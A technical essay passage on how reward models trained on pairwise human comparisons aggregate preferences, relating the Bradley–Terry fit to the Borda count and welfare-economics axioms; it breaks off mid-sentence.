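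Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained neural networks on the original dataset and on a version with near-copies added. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but descriptions about art had the highest once the copies were added. With the weighted loss, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same. The test shows that the problem can arise in a neural network that sees each response only once. It provides little evidence of how common the problem is, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so neatly into topics.

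The method also requires a decision about which responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for a given text representation, distance measure and space of possible responses. Two answers to a medical question may differ by a single "not". If the representation places them close together, the method would treat them as near-copies, and the assumption that annotators value similar responses similarly would fail.

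### Scores built from shared features

So far each response has had its own score, but a real reward model computes scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, analyze the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features:

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + …

Here x₁(y) is the value of the first feature for response y, and training adjusts only the weights θ. This is the case when developers build a reward model on a pretrained network and train only the last layer. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the same features, so the model could represent any single annotator's ranking perfectly.

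The restriction removes most of the equalities behind the Borda result. The slope of the loss with respect to θ₁ is the sum, over all responses, of

x₁(y) × (predicted wins of y − actual wins of y).

When the training loss is at its minimum, this sum is zero for each feature. With a hundred responses and two features, training has to satisfy only two such conditions. If each response had its own score, training would have to match the wins of all hundred. The two-feature model can therefore overestimate one response's wins, as long as its errors on other responses offset this in both sums.

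Ge and colleagues test the resulting rankings against two requirements. Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, requires that one response rank above another if every annotator prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the features can express it. The ideal Bradley–Terry fit satisfies unanimity, because the Borda count does, but violates majority consistency, as Example A shows. When the score is linear in the features, the fit violates both. Apart from trivial cases, the proof covers every convex loss function that never decreases as the model's error grows, so switching to another common loss, such as the hinge loss, doesn't help.

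Their counterexample starts with three responses, P, Q and R, whose features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of annotators rank them P, Q, R and the rest rank them R, Q, P. With only three responses, the features don't limit the fit, so the model fits the ideal scores of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The only weights that produce these scores are θ₁ = 0.47 and θ₂ = 0, so the second feature has no effect on the scores.

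We can extend the example with a close copy of each response. The copies of P and Q are 0.01 lower than the originals on the first feature, and the copy of R, R′, is at (−0.01, 0.015). The majority values both features equally, so it slightly prefers R′ to R. The minority wants as little as possible of the first feature, so it also prefers R′. The fitted weights barely change, because ranking two such similar responses in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. R′ therefore scores slightly below R, even though every annotator prefers R′. The majority's own ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so the fit also violates majority consistency.

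Reversing two almost identical responses matters because the model uses the same weights to score every later response. A new response at (−2, 3) differs from R in the same direction as R′ does, but 200 times as much. All annotators would prefer it to R, yet the model would score it about 0.9 lower and predict that it loses to R about 70% of the time.

Ge and colleagues first tried a loss that penalizes the model only for disagreeing with the majority on a pair. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that any rule that uses only the direction of each majority must violate unanimity in this setting. Such a rule cannot distinguish a majority of 51% from one of 100%. They then designed "Leximax Copeland subject to PO", which ranks responses by the majority contests they win while respecting every unanimous preference. It satisfies both majority consistency and unanimity, but developers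 cannot obtain it just by minimizing a loss over individual comparisons, which is their current method.

### Changing the data instead of the loss

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, look for a remedy that keeps the usual training method. They consider systems that judge responses by a few written principles, and they treat each principle as a voter. Unanimity is rare among thousands of annotators but more likely among a few principles, since one response can easily be both more helpful and less toxic than another. A reward model that violates unanimity could then favor the response that is worse on both.

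They explain the failure by a limit on the size of the weights θ, which all comparisons share. When voters disagree about a pair, a large gap between its scores increases the training loss, because the model will be confidently wrong about some of the votes. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can become. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, have the most influence on these weights, so a rare or slight difference can end up with the wrong sign even if nobody disputes it.

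A more flexible reward function doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any degree in the features. In their construction, two thirds of the votes go to whichever response has more of the first feature and one third to whichever has more of the second. The responses lie along lines on which any gain in the first feature comes with twice as large a loss in the second, so the total of the two features falls as the first rises. On each line, a lower total therefore predicts majority support. When the responses are suitably placed, the best-fitting polynomial rewards a low total. It then scores one response below another that has slightly less of both features, even though every voter prefers the first.

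The counterexample needs more responses as the polynomial's degree rises: 4 for degree 1 and 8 for degree 2. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. These proofs show that failures exist for some datasets, but not how often a large reward model reverses a preference that everyone shares.

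Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to change which comparisons the model learns from. With linear scores, only the difference between the features of two responses matters, and it has a direction and a length. They prove that the fit respects unanimity if these differences cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length, provided that at least two voters have different priorities. Under these conditions, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the weights θ and the angle between θ and that voter's own weights. If θ ranked a unanimously preferred direction the wrong way, rotating θ toward that direction without changing its size would reduce its angle to every voter's weights. This would lower every voter's loss, so the original θ could not have been the minimum.

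Both conditions are necessary in general. Even with uniform directions, unanimity can fail if differences are longer in some directions than in others. Developers could fix the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and might require new data, because the number of possible directions grows quickly with the number of features. The theorem also assumes a continuous supply of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how large a finite sample would have to be.

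Majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. Suppose 51% of the votes follow one set of weights and 49% follow another. Majority consistency requires the model to adopt the first set completely, and to switch to the second if two percentage points of the votes change sides. A compromise between the two sets may be more sensible. This is essentially the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet, applied to directions in a feature space instead of candidates.

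### What a representation can distinguish

Reward models also differ in which responses they can distinguish. A network first turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and its final part turns this list into a score, so two responses with the same representation must receive the same score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure how much this costs. They start from the excess loss, the difference between the model's loss and that of an ideal predictor that knows every win probability. They then consider an intermediate table, in which each win probability is an average over all the pairs that look the same to the model. The excess loss splits exactly into two KL divergences:

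excess loss = (actual table to averaged table) + (averaged table to the model's predictions).

Dong and colleagues call the first part the embedding loss, which measures the information lost when the representation merges different responses. They call the second part the agreement cost, which measures how far the averaged table is from one that scores can reproduce. The agreement cost is zero if the representation merges all responses, because every averaged win probability is then 50%. Distinguishing all of them removes the embedding loss but keeps every cycle in the data.

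Their example is an even cycle in which each of three responses beats the next two thirds of the time. Each response has two yes-or-no features, and the first and third responses share the first feature. If the representation contains only that feature, averaging turns every win probability into 50%. If it contains both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but the best scores are equal because the cycle is even. The costs per comparison of two different responses are:

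| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer representation moves the whole loss from one column to the other without changing the total.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation can make the overall fit worse, and that the best size depends on the dataset. They tested this on simulated data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot conversations). For the real data, they represented the text with pretrained networks and varied the number of dimensions. As the number rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost increased, and the excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate size.

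The two opposing trends follow from the theory, but the intermediate minimum needs a different explanation. If a richer representation keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one, it can reproduce every set of scores that the simpler one allows. With the best possible scores, the agreement cost therefore cannot rise by more than the embedding loss falls. If the total of the two rises, the scores must be suboptimal, for instance because training stopped early or a model with many dimensions overfitted a small dataset. The richer representation does not itself raise the total, but developers do face both problems, so the finding may still matter in practice.

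The researchers also simulated repeated training, in which each round fits a new reward and then shifts the supply of responses toward those with high rewards. The excess loss rose over ten rounds. They also proved that this process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, since any difference would shift the supply again.

A reward model that merges responses can still rank them by a form of Borda count. If training can choose a separate score for each group of merged responses, the proof for the ideal case applies to the groups, and the model ranks them by the average Borda count of their members. In Example A, if the representation cannot distinguish b from c, the two share a score and a comes first, because c lowers their average. A response that everyone prefers to a rival can now rank below it if the representation merges the preferred response with much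 worse ones. In a typical reward model, however, training can't choose each group's score separately, because the final part of the network computes all the scores with the same parameters, as in the linear case.

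## The welfare criterion that matches Borda

Chambers and Hayashi start with the problem of choosing a gift for a friend who picks x when offered x and y, but picks y when offered x, y and z. You could give x, which won the direct comparison, or y, which won against more competition. They argue that the friend's choices cannot settle this, so any answer includes a value judgment by the giver. They work out which ways of making such judgments stay consistent from one set of choices to the next. When all the choices come from pairs and every pair counts equally, only the Borda ranking satisfies their conditions, and this is also the ranking of the idealized reward model.

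### From choice frequencies to a ranking

The data form a table p that gives, for each situation θ (a menu and a frame), the share p(x|θ) of occasions on which the person chose x. An individual welfare functional is a rule that turns every such table into a complete ranking. Below, x ≿ y means that x is at least as good as y, x ≻ y that x is better, and x ~ y that they tie. Chambers and Hayashi treat the ranking as a suitable proxy for welfare, not as the person's true preference, because they find it unclear what a true preference would look like.

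They set out the axioms in two 2008 working papers, and the statements here follow the March version. The abstract of Chambers and Hayashi's 2012 journal article describes the same main axiom and the same kind of formula.

The main axiom, Combination, concerns the merging of two tables p and q:

If x ≿ y under p and x ≿ y under q, then x ≿ y under λp + (1 − λ)q, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

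If x is strictly better under one of the two tables, it must also be strictly better under the merged one. Chambers and Hayashi imagine a person who faces the same choices every day but chooses differently on weekdays and weekends. If the weekday choices and the weekend choices both support x over y, the whole week's choices should too. In the September version, they add an interpretation they credit to the economist Mark Machina. A person chooses according to p on cloudy days and q on sunny days, and an economist cannot tell which kind of day it is. If x is at least as good as y on both kinds of day, the economist can rank x over y without knowing the weather. The weather is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

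Two technical axioms accompany Combination. Diversity requires that for any four distinct options x, y, z and w, some table yields x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w, so the economist cannot impose one ranking whatever the person chooses. It places no condition on sets of three options, and the September version assumes at least four. Continuity requires the set of tables for which x ≿ y to be closed, meaning that if x ≿ y holds under a sequence of tables converging to p, it also holds under p.

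These three axioms imply a linear formula, in which each option's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries in the table. The sum may include entries for other options, so, as Chambers and Hayashi remark, a ranking of apples over oranges could depend on how often the person chooses bananas. Binary Independence/Monotonicity rules this out. Its first part requires that if p and q have the same choice frequencies for x and for y, then x ≿ y under p exactly when x ≿ y under q. Its second part requires that if x ≿ y under p, and q differs only in that the person chooses x more often or y less often, then x ≻ y under q.

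Menus of two need further axioms, because every win for one option is a loss for the other. Binary Independence still prevents comparisons between z and w from affecting the ranking of x and y, but it doesn't determine how much of a result to credit to the winner and how much to hold against the loser. Proportionality does. Suppose that y ~ z ≻ x under p, and that p′ differs from p only in the choices between x and y. The axiom is then:

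If x ~ z under (1 − λ)p + λp′, then x ~ y under (1 − λ/2)p + (λ/2)p′.

For example, suppose y and z both have a Borda count of 1.1 and x has a count of 0.8. If the person starts choosing x over y more often, x's count equals z's after a shift of 30 percentage points. It equals y's after only 15, because y's count falls as fast as x's rises.

The other extra axiom, Strong Dummy, covers two options that never win against anything else:

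If p(x|θ) = p(y|θ) = 0 in every situation except those with the menu {x, y}, and the person chooses x and y equally often there, then x ~ y.

Chambers and Hayashi prove that a rule satisfies all these axioms if and only if it ranks options by

W(x) = Σ u(x,θ) p(x|θ), summed over the situations θ in which x is available,

where every weight u(x,θ) is positive and the weights are varied enough to satisfy Diversity. In addition, x and y must have the same weight in the menu {x, y}, or the same total weight if that menu comes in several frames. The weights express what Chambers and Hayashi call the economist's "prior view" of how much each choice matters.

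The last axiom, Neutrality, requires that the options' names not matter. If π is any relabeling, then x ≿ y under p exactly when π(x) ≿ π(y) under the relabeled table. With one frame per menu, the weights can then depend only on menu size. On the friend's two choices alone, x has a welfare of u(2) and y of u(3), so someone who thinks being chosen from a larger menu means more should give y. If the person had chosen consistently from every menu, all positive weights would produce the same ranking, so the weights matter only when the choices are inconsistent.

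### The match with the reward model

Comparison labels come from menus of two. If the table covers every pair once, with a single frame for each, Neutrality gives every entry the same weight u(2), and the formula becomes

W(x) = u(2) × Σ p(x,b), summed over the rivals b of x.

The sum is the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the idealized Bradley–Terry fit ranks options in the same order. Together, the two theorems imply that an idealized reward model applies Chambers and Hayashi's criterion with equal weights. If there are at least four options, no other ranking rule for complete pairwise data satisfies all the axioms.

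A short calculation shows why the alternatives drop out. Given Combination, Continuity, Binary Independence and Neutrality, the ranking of x and y must depend on the sign of an expression of the form

A [p(x,y) − 1/2] + B Σ [p(x,c) − p(y,c)], summed over the other options c.

A is the weight on the direct comparison, and B is the weight on each third option. To rule out cycles when there are at least four options, the expression for x and y plus the expression for y and z must equal the expression for x and z. On the left side of this equation, p(x,y) has coefficient A − B, because a win for x over y is also a loss for y. On the right side, it has coefficient B. Hence A = 2B, and the expression for x and y is proportional to the difference between their Borda counts. On complete pairwise data, Neutrality therefore makes Proportionality and Strong Dummy redundant.

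Chambers and Hayashi's criterion matches Borda only in how it ranks the options. The sizes of the gaps between scores have no meaning under that criterion, although policy training depends on them.

### When sampling sets the weights

Chambers and Hayashi deliberately leave out how often each menu appears. In their example, a person chooses between x and y ten times, but only once between y and z and once between x and z. Counting wins would favor x and y over z merely because z is rarely offered. Their table contains the share of choices each option receives within each menu, so this imbalance disappears before the economist chooses any weights.

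In reward training, the Bradley–Terry fit allows for how often each option appears, but the imbalance still affects how x ranks against y. By the rule for three options, the direct comparison between x and y has a multiplier of 20, instead of 2 under equal sampling, so their results against z hardly affect how the two rank. The sampling frequencies therefore act as the prior view that Chambers and Hayashi assign to the economist.

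How many of the axioms survive depends on how uneven the sampling is.

| Frequency of pairs | Ranking | Combination and Binary Independence | Proportionality and Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Borda count | Hold | Hold |
| Two independent draws from an uneven source | Weighted Borda count | Hold | Fail |
| Arbitrary, with four or more options | Not always a Borda count | Can fail | Can fail |

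With independent draws, each win counts in proportion to how often the base model produces the defeated rival. The base model in the earlier example produces a 50% of the time and b 30% of the time. If annotators shift ten percentage points of their choices between the two from b to a, a's weighted count rises by 0.03 and b's falls by 0.05, whereas proportionality would require the changes to be equal in size.

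Combination can fail when the pair frequencies are arbitrary. Suppose developers compare a with c, c with d, and d with b, all equally often, and make no other comparisons. They might do this if the four responses came from successive versions of a model and they compared each version only with the one before. The Bradley–Terry model fits such a chain perfectly, so the predicted odds of a over b are the product of the odds along the chain.

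| Data | a over c | c over d | d over b | Predicted: a over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 90% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Weekends | 40% | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Both, in equal parts | 65% | 20% | 65% | 46% |

The reward model ranks a above b on the weekday data and on the weekend data, but ranks b above a on the two together. Merging the data averages the win rates, and the average of 90% and 40% is 65%, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. The comparisons at both ends of the chain would need odds of about 2.4 to 1 to keep the prediction at 60%. The reversal still occurs if developers also compare each of the three missing pairs 1% as often as the pairs in the chain, with even results. The predictions are then still about 60% on the weekday data, 60% on the weekend data and 47% on the merged data.

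The chain violates Binary Independence too. In the merged data, raising c's win rate over d from 20% to 30% moves a back ahead of b, although neither is part of that comparison. In *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, Csató (2016) proves that no self-consistent ranking method can always ignore matches that don't involve the two competitors being ranked. A method is self-consistent if competitors with equal results against equally strong opponents tie, and one with better results or stronger opponents ranks higher. The conflict disappears in round-robin tournaments, where all competitors meet equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit is self-consistent, by nearly the same argument that establishes the Borda order, so on uneven data it must violate independence somewhere.

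Combination resembles order preservation in the study of tournaments. A method preserves order if a player who ranks above another in each half of a season also does so over the whole season, provided that everyone plays equally many matches in each half. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2017) shows that no self-consistent method always preserves order. This is only a partial defense of the Bradley–Terry model, because the theorem lets the schedule differ between the two halves, whereas the weekdays and weekends in the chain have the same schedule. With a fixed schedule, a method can satisfy both requirements, for example by choosing scores whose differences are as close as possible, in squared error, to p(a,b) − 1/2. These scores are linear in the win rates, so merging data with the same schedule cannot reverse a ranking. In the chain, a and b would tie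 in all three rows. When all pairs are equally common, this method also gives the Borda order.

The violation may be tolerable in exchange for other good properties. *Paired comparisons analysis* (González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, 2014) compared several ranking methods on a list of axioms and found the Bradley–Terry fit among the best. But a developer who wants the welfare interpretation must sample pairs evenly or reweight the comparisons so that each pair counts equally.

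### What pairwise proportions can reveal

One argument for the Borda count is practical. Siththaranjan and colleagues ask whether developers could implement other voting rules by changing how they estimate scores. Among positional scoring rules, a large family of rules that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, only Borda can be computed from pairwise proportions.

An example with two voters shows why. If one ranks three options a, b, c and the other c, b, a, every pairwise contest is a tie. Every contest is also a tie if the two rankings are a, c, b and b, c, a. A method that uses only pairwise proportions must therefore give both electorates the same outcome. Suppose a rule gives 1 point for first place, s points for second and none for last. In the first electorate, a and c get 1 point each and b gets 2s. In the second, a and b get 1 point each and c gets 2s. The two outcomes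 agree only if s is 1/2, the Borda value. With more than three options, the same argument applies to any three adjacent places while the other options stay fixed, so the points must fall by equal steps from first place to last.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons therefore cannot implement plurality voting, which counts only first places, however much data the developers collect. They would need to know each annotator's top choice. The argument doesn't exclude rules that use the pairwise results directly, such as counting majority wins.

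### Third options as evidence

The most common objection to the Borda count is that third options can change how it ranks a pair. If b beat c 70% of the time in Example A instead of 90%, its count would fall to 1.1 and a would come first, even though nobody had changed their mind about a and b. The influence of third options grows with their number. The direct comparison counts twice as much as the results against any one third option, but with ten options there are eight third options. A person might reasonably object that their own choices between two answers should decide which is better for them.

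The economist Kenneth Arrow made this complaint into an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, the social ranking of x and y may depend only on how individuals rank x against y. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) replies that the axiom discards evidence about how strongly people prefer one option to another. In his example, 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x beats y by 245 points to 210. If the first group changes its ranking to x, y, z, then y wins by 255 to 245. No voter has switched the order of x and y, but the first group no longer ranks z between them, which suggests that its preference for x over y is weaker than it seemed.

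Maskin makes the inference precise by assuming that an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three candidates, so any assignment of utilities to them is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. The expected gap between x and y is then larger when z lies between them than when it doesn't. For instance, if the utilities are three independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap is 0.5 with z in between and 0.25 otherwise.

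He therefore weakens Arrow's axiom. His version requires two sets of rankings to produce the same social ranking of x and y if each voter ranks x and y the same way in both and places the same number of options between them. This still excludes spoilers, candidates who change the result by splitting the vote. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality voting, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% group moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win. The modified axiom rules out this reversal because Rubio is never between the other two.

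Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies the modified axiom and five mild conditions. The rule must handle every possible set of rankings, treat voters alike, treat options alike, and respond positively when an option gains support. The fifth condition is that if separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, that ranking's top option must also come first when the groups merge. This is much weaker than Combination, which covers every pair of options and applies even when the groups' full rankings differ. Maskin's result rests mainly on how third options may affect the comparison of two others, whereas Chambers and Hayashi rely mainly on what should happen when data are merged.

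Example A illustrates the inference. An option is one step above another if it ranks immediately above it, and two steps above if a third option lies between them. In 60% of contexts a is one step above b, in 30% b is two steps above a, and in 10% b is one step above a. Per 100 contexts, that makes 60 steps for a and 70 for b. Maskin notes that the Borda count lets one two-step preference cancel two one-step preferences, which is a particular way of comparing strength of feeling between people. If the table describes one person, the comparison is between that person's strength of feeling on different days.

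The utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues chose for this example also show how the inference can go wrong. Option a is better than b by 7 units of utility in the 60% of contexts where it is one step ahead, while b is better by only 3 where it is two steps ahead. This doesn't contradict Maskin, whose result is about averages for an observer who cannot tell the options apart in advance, but developers often can. A slightly improved paraphrase of y that ranks between x and y adds a step without indicating that anyone prefers x more strongly. The defense of third options is therefore stronger when the responses differ in substance than when many are near-copies.

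### Whose weights?

Another objection is that the weights reflect the economist's judgment rather than that of the person whose welfare is at stake. Chambers and Hayashi accept this because they consider every such method subjective, and they reply that it is better to state the judgment openly. An economist who explains the contradictions with a psychological model also has to choose the model, and several models can often explain the same choices but imply different things about welfare.

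With complete pairwise data, Neutrality makes all the weights equal, so the remaining judgment lies mostly in how the data were put together. Someone chose which responses to include, decided not to ask for choices from larger menus, and decided to count every occasion equally. Chambers and Hayashi describe a person who consumes x in the first five periods and y in the last five. The person has plausibly tried both and learned that y is better, but the table contains only a 50% share for each. A reward model loses the same information when it pools an annotator's first labels with those from months later.

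Their framework also assumes that a consistent chooser is right about what is good for him or her. They mention addiction, where a person may choose a substance every time and still be worse off for it. Diversity and the other axioms exclude any rule that overrides such choices, so an economist who wants to override them must do it before filling in the table.

### A complete ranking from larger menus

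Horan and Sprumont (2015), in *Welfare criteria from choice*, also derive a complete ranking from inconsistent choices, but they use different evidence. Their "sequential solution" ranks first the option the person chooses from the full set. It ranks second the option the person chooses after the first is removed, and so on down to the last pair.

They prove that only this rule satisfies three axioms. Admissibility requires the rule to follow the person's choices whenever a single ranking explains them all. Neutrality again means that names don't matter. Persistence requires that if two people have the same welfare ranking, and a third person's choice from every menu matches at least one of theirs, the third person has that ranking too. The rule also completes Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation without contradicting it.

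Persistence rules out ranking options by counting choices. One such rule ranks three options by how many menus the person chooses each from, and breaks ties by the direct comparison.

| Menu | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | y | x | y |
| x, y | x | x | x |
| x, z | x | z | z |
| y, z | y | y | y |
| Ranking by number of choices | x, y, z | x, y, z | y, z, x |

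The third person always agrees with one of the other two but ends up with a different ranking. Horan and Sprumont find persistence natural but don't claim it is morally compelling. They show that the counting rule satisfies a weaker form of it. Chambers and Hayashi would not object to counting, since their Combination axiom averages choice frequencies instead of picking one person's choice from each menu.

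To rank ten responses, the sequential solution needs nine choices, from menus of ten, nine, eight and so on down to two. Comparison labels can supply only the choice from two, and they do not generally determine the others. In both two-voter electorates, every pairwise proportion is 50%, but the voters would pick a and c from the full menu in one and a and b in the other. Example A is an exception. If every context has a consistent ranking, any mix of contexts that produces Example A's table has a in first place at least 50% of the time and b at most 40%. Taking the most frequent choice from each menu, the sequential solution would rank the options a, b, c, whereas the Borda count puts b first.

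Developers could collect the missing evidence by showing annotators many responses at once, but any menu would include only some of the possible responses, and annotators might pick a different favorite from a different menu. The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the dataset, but it only needs annotators to compare two at a time.

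## Criteria that never overrule a consistent choice

When choices contradict each other, every complete ranking overrules some of them. The Borda count overrules the 60% of choices in Example A that favor a over b, and ranking a first would overrule the other 40%. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by ranking two options only if the person's choices never conflict about them. When applied to comparison labels, their rule ranks almost no pairs and loses its main theoretical guarantee.

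### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel write C(X, d) for what a person chooses from the menu X in the frame d. Their unambiguous choice relation, written P*, ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any menu X that contains both x and y, in any frame d.

A person doesn't have to choose x for x to rank above y. Someone who always picks z from a menu of x, y and z provides no evidence against that ranking.

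The relation P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that a person is offered all three options. The person can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. This contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that people choose something from every menu. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. Without cycles, every finite menu contains at least one option that P* doesn't rank below any other, so a planner always has something to recommend.

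However, P* need not be transitive. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. Then a P* b and b P* c, but a and c are unranked because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available. Still, a is the only option with nothing ranked above it.

No criterion can rank more pairs than P* without overruling a choice. If a criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then the person chose y from some menu that contained x, and the criterion treats that choice as one the person could have improved on. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) shows that P* is the only criterion that meets three requirements: it has no cycles, it ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it never treats as a mistake a choice the economist has accepted as evidence.

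### When annotators see only pairs

Both results depend on observing choices from the larger menus. If an economist observes only the three pairwise choices in the last example, then a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, so every option has another ranked above it. Bernheim's requirements then contradict each other, because respecting the person's unambiguous choices creates the cycle that the first requirement forbids.

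Comparison labels are this kind of data. The problem arises in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) with a "simplicity criterion", which would keep only one-off choices between two options because people may process those more accurately. Developers ask for pairwise comparisons for a similar reason, and they lose the same guarantee.

The guarantee returns if choices in each frame follow a consistent ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if each frame has its own utility function, and every menu can occur in every frame, then x P* y holds exactly when x has higher utility than y in every frame. P* is then a unanimity rule, the Pareto criterion applied to one person's different "selves". Unanimous preferences are transitive, and pairwise choices are enough to identify them.

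In Examples A and B, every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so P* ranks no pair. Collecting choices from larger menus wouldn't help, because additional choices can make an unambiguous pair ambiguous but never the reverse.

When labels are noisy, P* usually leaves a pair unranked. Suppose annotators agree that x is better than y, but each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that every label favors x is 60% with 10 labels, 8% with 50, and 0.6% with 100. With unlimited data, P* ranks nothing, however good x is. A Bradley–Terry model with finite scores implies the same result, because it never predicts a win probability of exactly 100%.

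Too few labels cause the opposite problem. If each pair has only one label, every pair looks unambiguous. When three responses are equally good and each pair gets one random label, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. So which pairs P* ranks in a real dataset depends heavily on how many labels developers collected for each pair, and that number has nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* approaches the ordinary preference ranking as anomalies become small, where the size of an anomaly is how far the chosen option is from the best one available. The result therefore covers noise from annotators who confuse only responses of nearly equal quality, and P* still ranks the pairs that differ by more. It doesn't cover an annotator who clicks the wrong button once in a thousand comparisons, because one slip can put a garbled response ahead of a good one.

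### Ignoring rare exceptions

One repair is to rank x above y if annotators choose x at least, say, 95% of the time. With fewer than 20 labels per pair, this is the same as requiring unanimity, because a single exception brings the share below 95%. MultiPref has only four labels per pair.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss a rule of this type, which they call the preponderance criterion, and raise two objections. First, frequency has no single meaning, since an economist can multiply the frames in which a person makes the same choice. A developer who collected labels under ten paraphrases of one instruction would give that instruction ten times the weight. Second, a rare frame may be the one in which people choose best. If one annotator in 25 checks the dosage in a medical answer and finds it wrong, while the others miss the error, the 95% rule discards the only labels that reflect it.

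The repair also brings back cycles, even if every annotator is consistent. For example, twenty equal groups of annotators could rank responses numbered 1 to 20. The first group ranks them in numerical order, the second ranks them 2, 3, …, 20, 1, and each later group again moves the top response to the bottom. Response 1 beats response 2 in every group except the one that starts with 2, which is 95% of the time. For the same reason, 2 beats 3, and so on up to 20, which beats 1.

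Larger menus don't remove this cycle. When annotators choose from all twenty responses, each response receives 5% of the choices, and the rule ignores shares that small. The proof that P* has no cycles relied on the person choosing something, but with a 5% tolerance, the ignored shares in a cycle of k options can add up to 5k%, which reaches 100% when k is 20. A stricter threshold requires a longer cycle but doesn't rule cycles out. At 99%, a cycle needs a hundred responses, which a language model can easily generate.

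With fewer than twenty responses and consistent annotators, the 95% rule cannot produce a cycle, but it ranks nothing in Examples A and B. In Example A, a threshold of 90% ranks b above c, and a threshold of 60% produces the full majority order of a, b, c. In Example B, a threshold of 60% ranks x above y and y above z, and a threshold of 55% also ranks z above x, which completes a cycle.

### When Borda overrules a unanimous choice

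P* requires only that another criterion not reverse a choice that the person always makes. The Borda count can violate even this on pairwise data. Suppose that annotators always choose x over y, always choose y over both z and w, always choose z and w over x, and split evenly between z and w. The Borda count then ranks y above x.

| | against x | against y | against z | against w | Borda count | Fitted score |
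|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.06 |
| z | 1 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| w | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 | 0.53 |

The Borda count ranks y first and x last. The idealized Bradley–Terry fit predicts that y beats x 74% of the time, although no annotator chose y over x. This can happen only with at least four options. With three, y can make up its loss to x against only one other option, so it can at most tie with x.

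One person can produce such a table by following a simple rule. *The transitive core* (Nishimura 2018) describes a cycle from regret theory, in which people give large differences more than proportional weight. The same numbers work as scores for a response's accuracy, clarity and tone. Let x score 2, 1 and 0, y score 0, 2 and 1, and z score 1, 0 and 2. Each response has one large advantage over the next and two small disadvantages. Someone for whom the large advantage outweighs the two small disadvantages always chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If w is a copy of z, the choices match the table. Without the copy, all three Borda counts would be 1.

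It's hard to fault Borda for the reversal on pairwise data alone. Because x, y and z form a cycle, any complete ranking must overrule at least one unanimous choice, and the Borda ranking overrules only one of the five. The objection is stronger if the same person also picks x from every larger menu that contains both x and y, and picks y from the menu of y, z and w. Then x P* y, y P* z and y P* w, with no cycle, and x is the only option with nothing ranked above it by P*, but a reward model trained on the pairwise choices still puts x last.

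None of this can happen if every annotator has a consistent ranking. If they all rank x above y, then x has at least as high a win rate as y against every third option, for the reason given earlier for weighted Borda counts. The difference between the Borda counts is therefore

Borda count of x − Borda count of y = 1 + Σ [p(x,c) − p(y,c)] ≥ 1,

where the sum runs over the other options c. The 1 comes from the direct comparison, which x always wins.

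The protection weakens quickly once agreement is less than complete. Let a share q of consistent annotators prefer x to y, and let there be n options. Each annotator who prefers x places it at least one step above y, and each who prefers y places it at most n − 1 steps above x. The Borda count of x therefore exceeds that of y by at least

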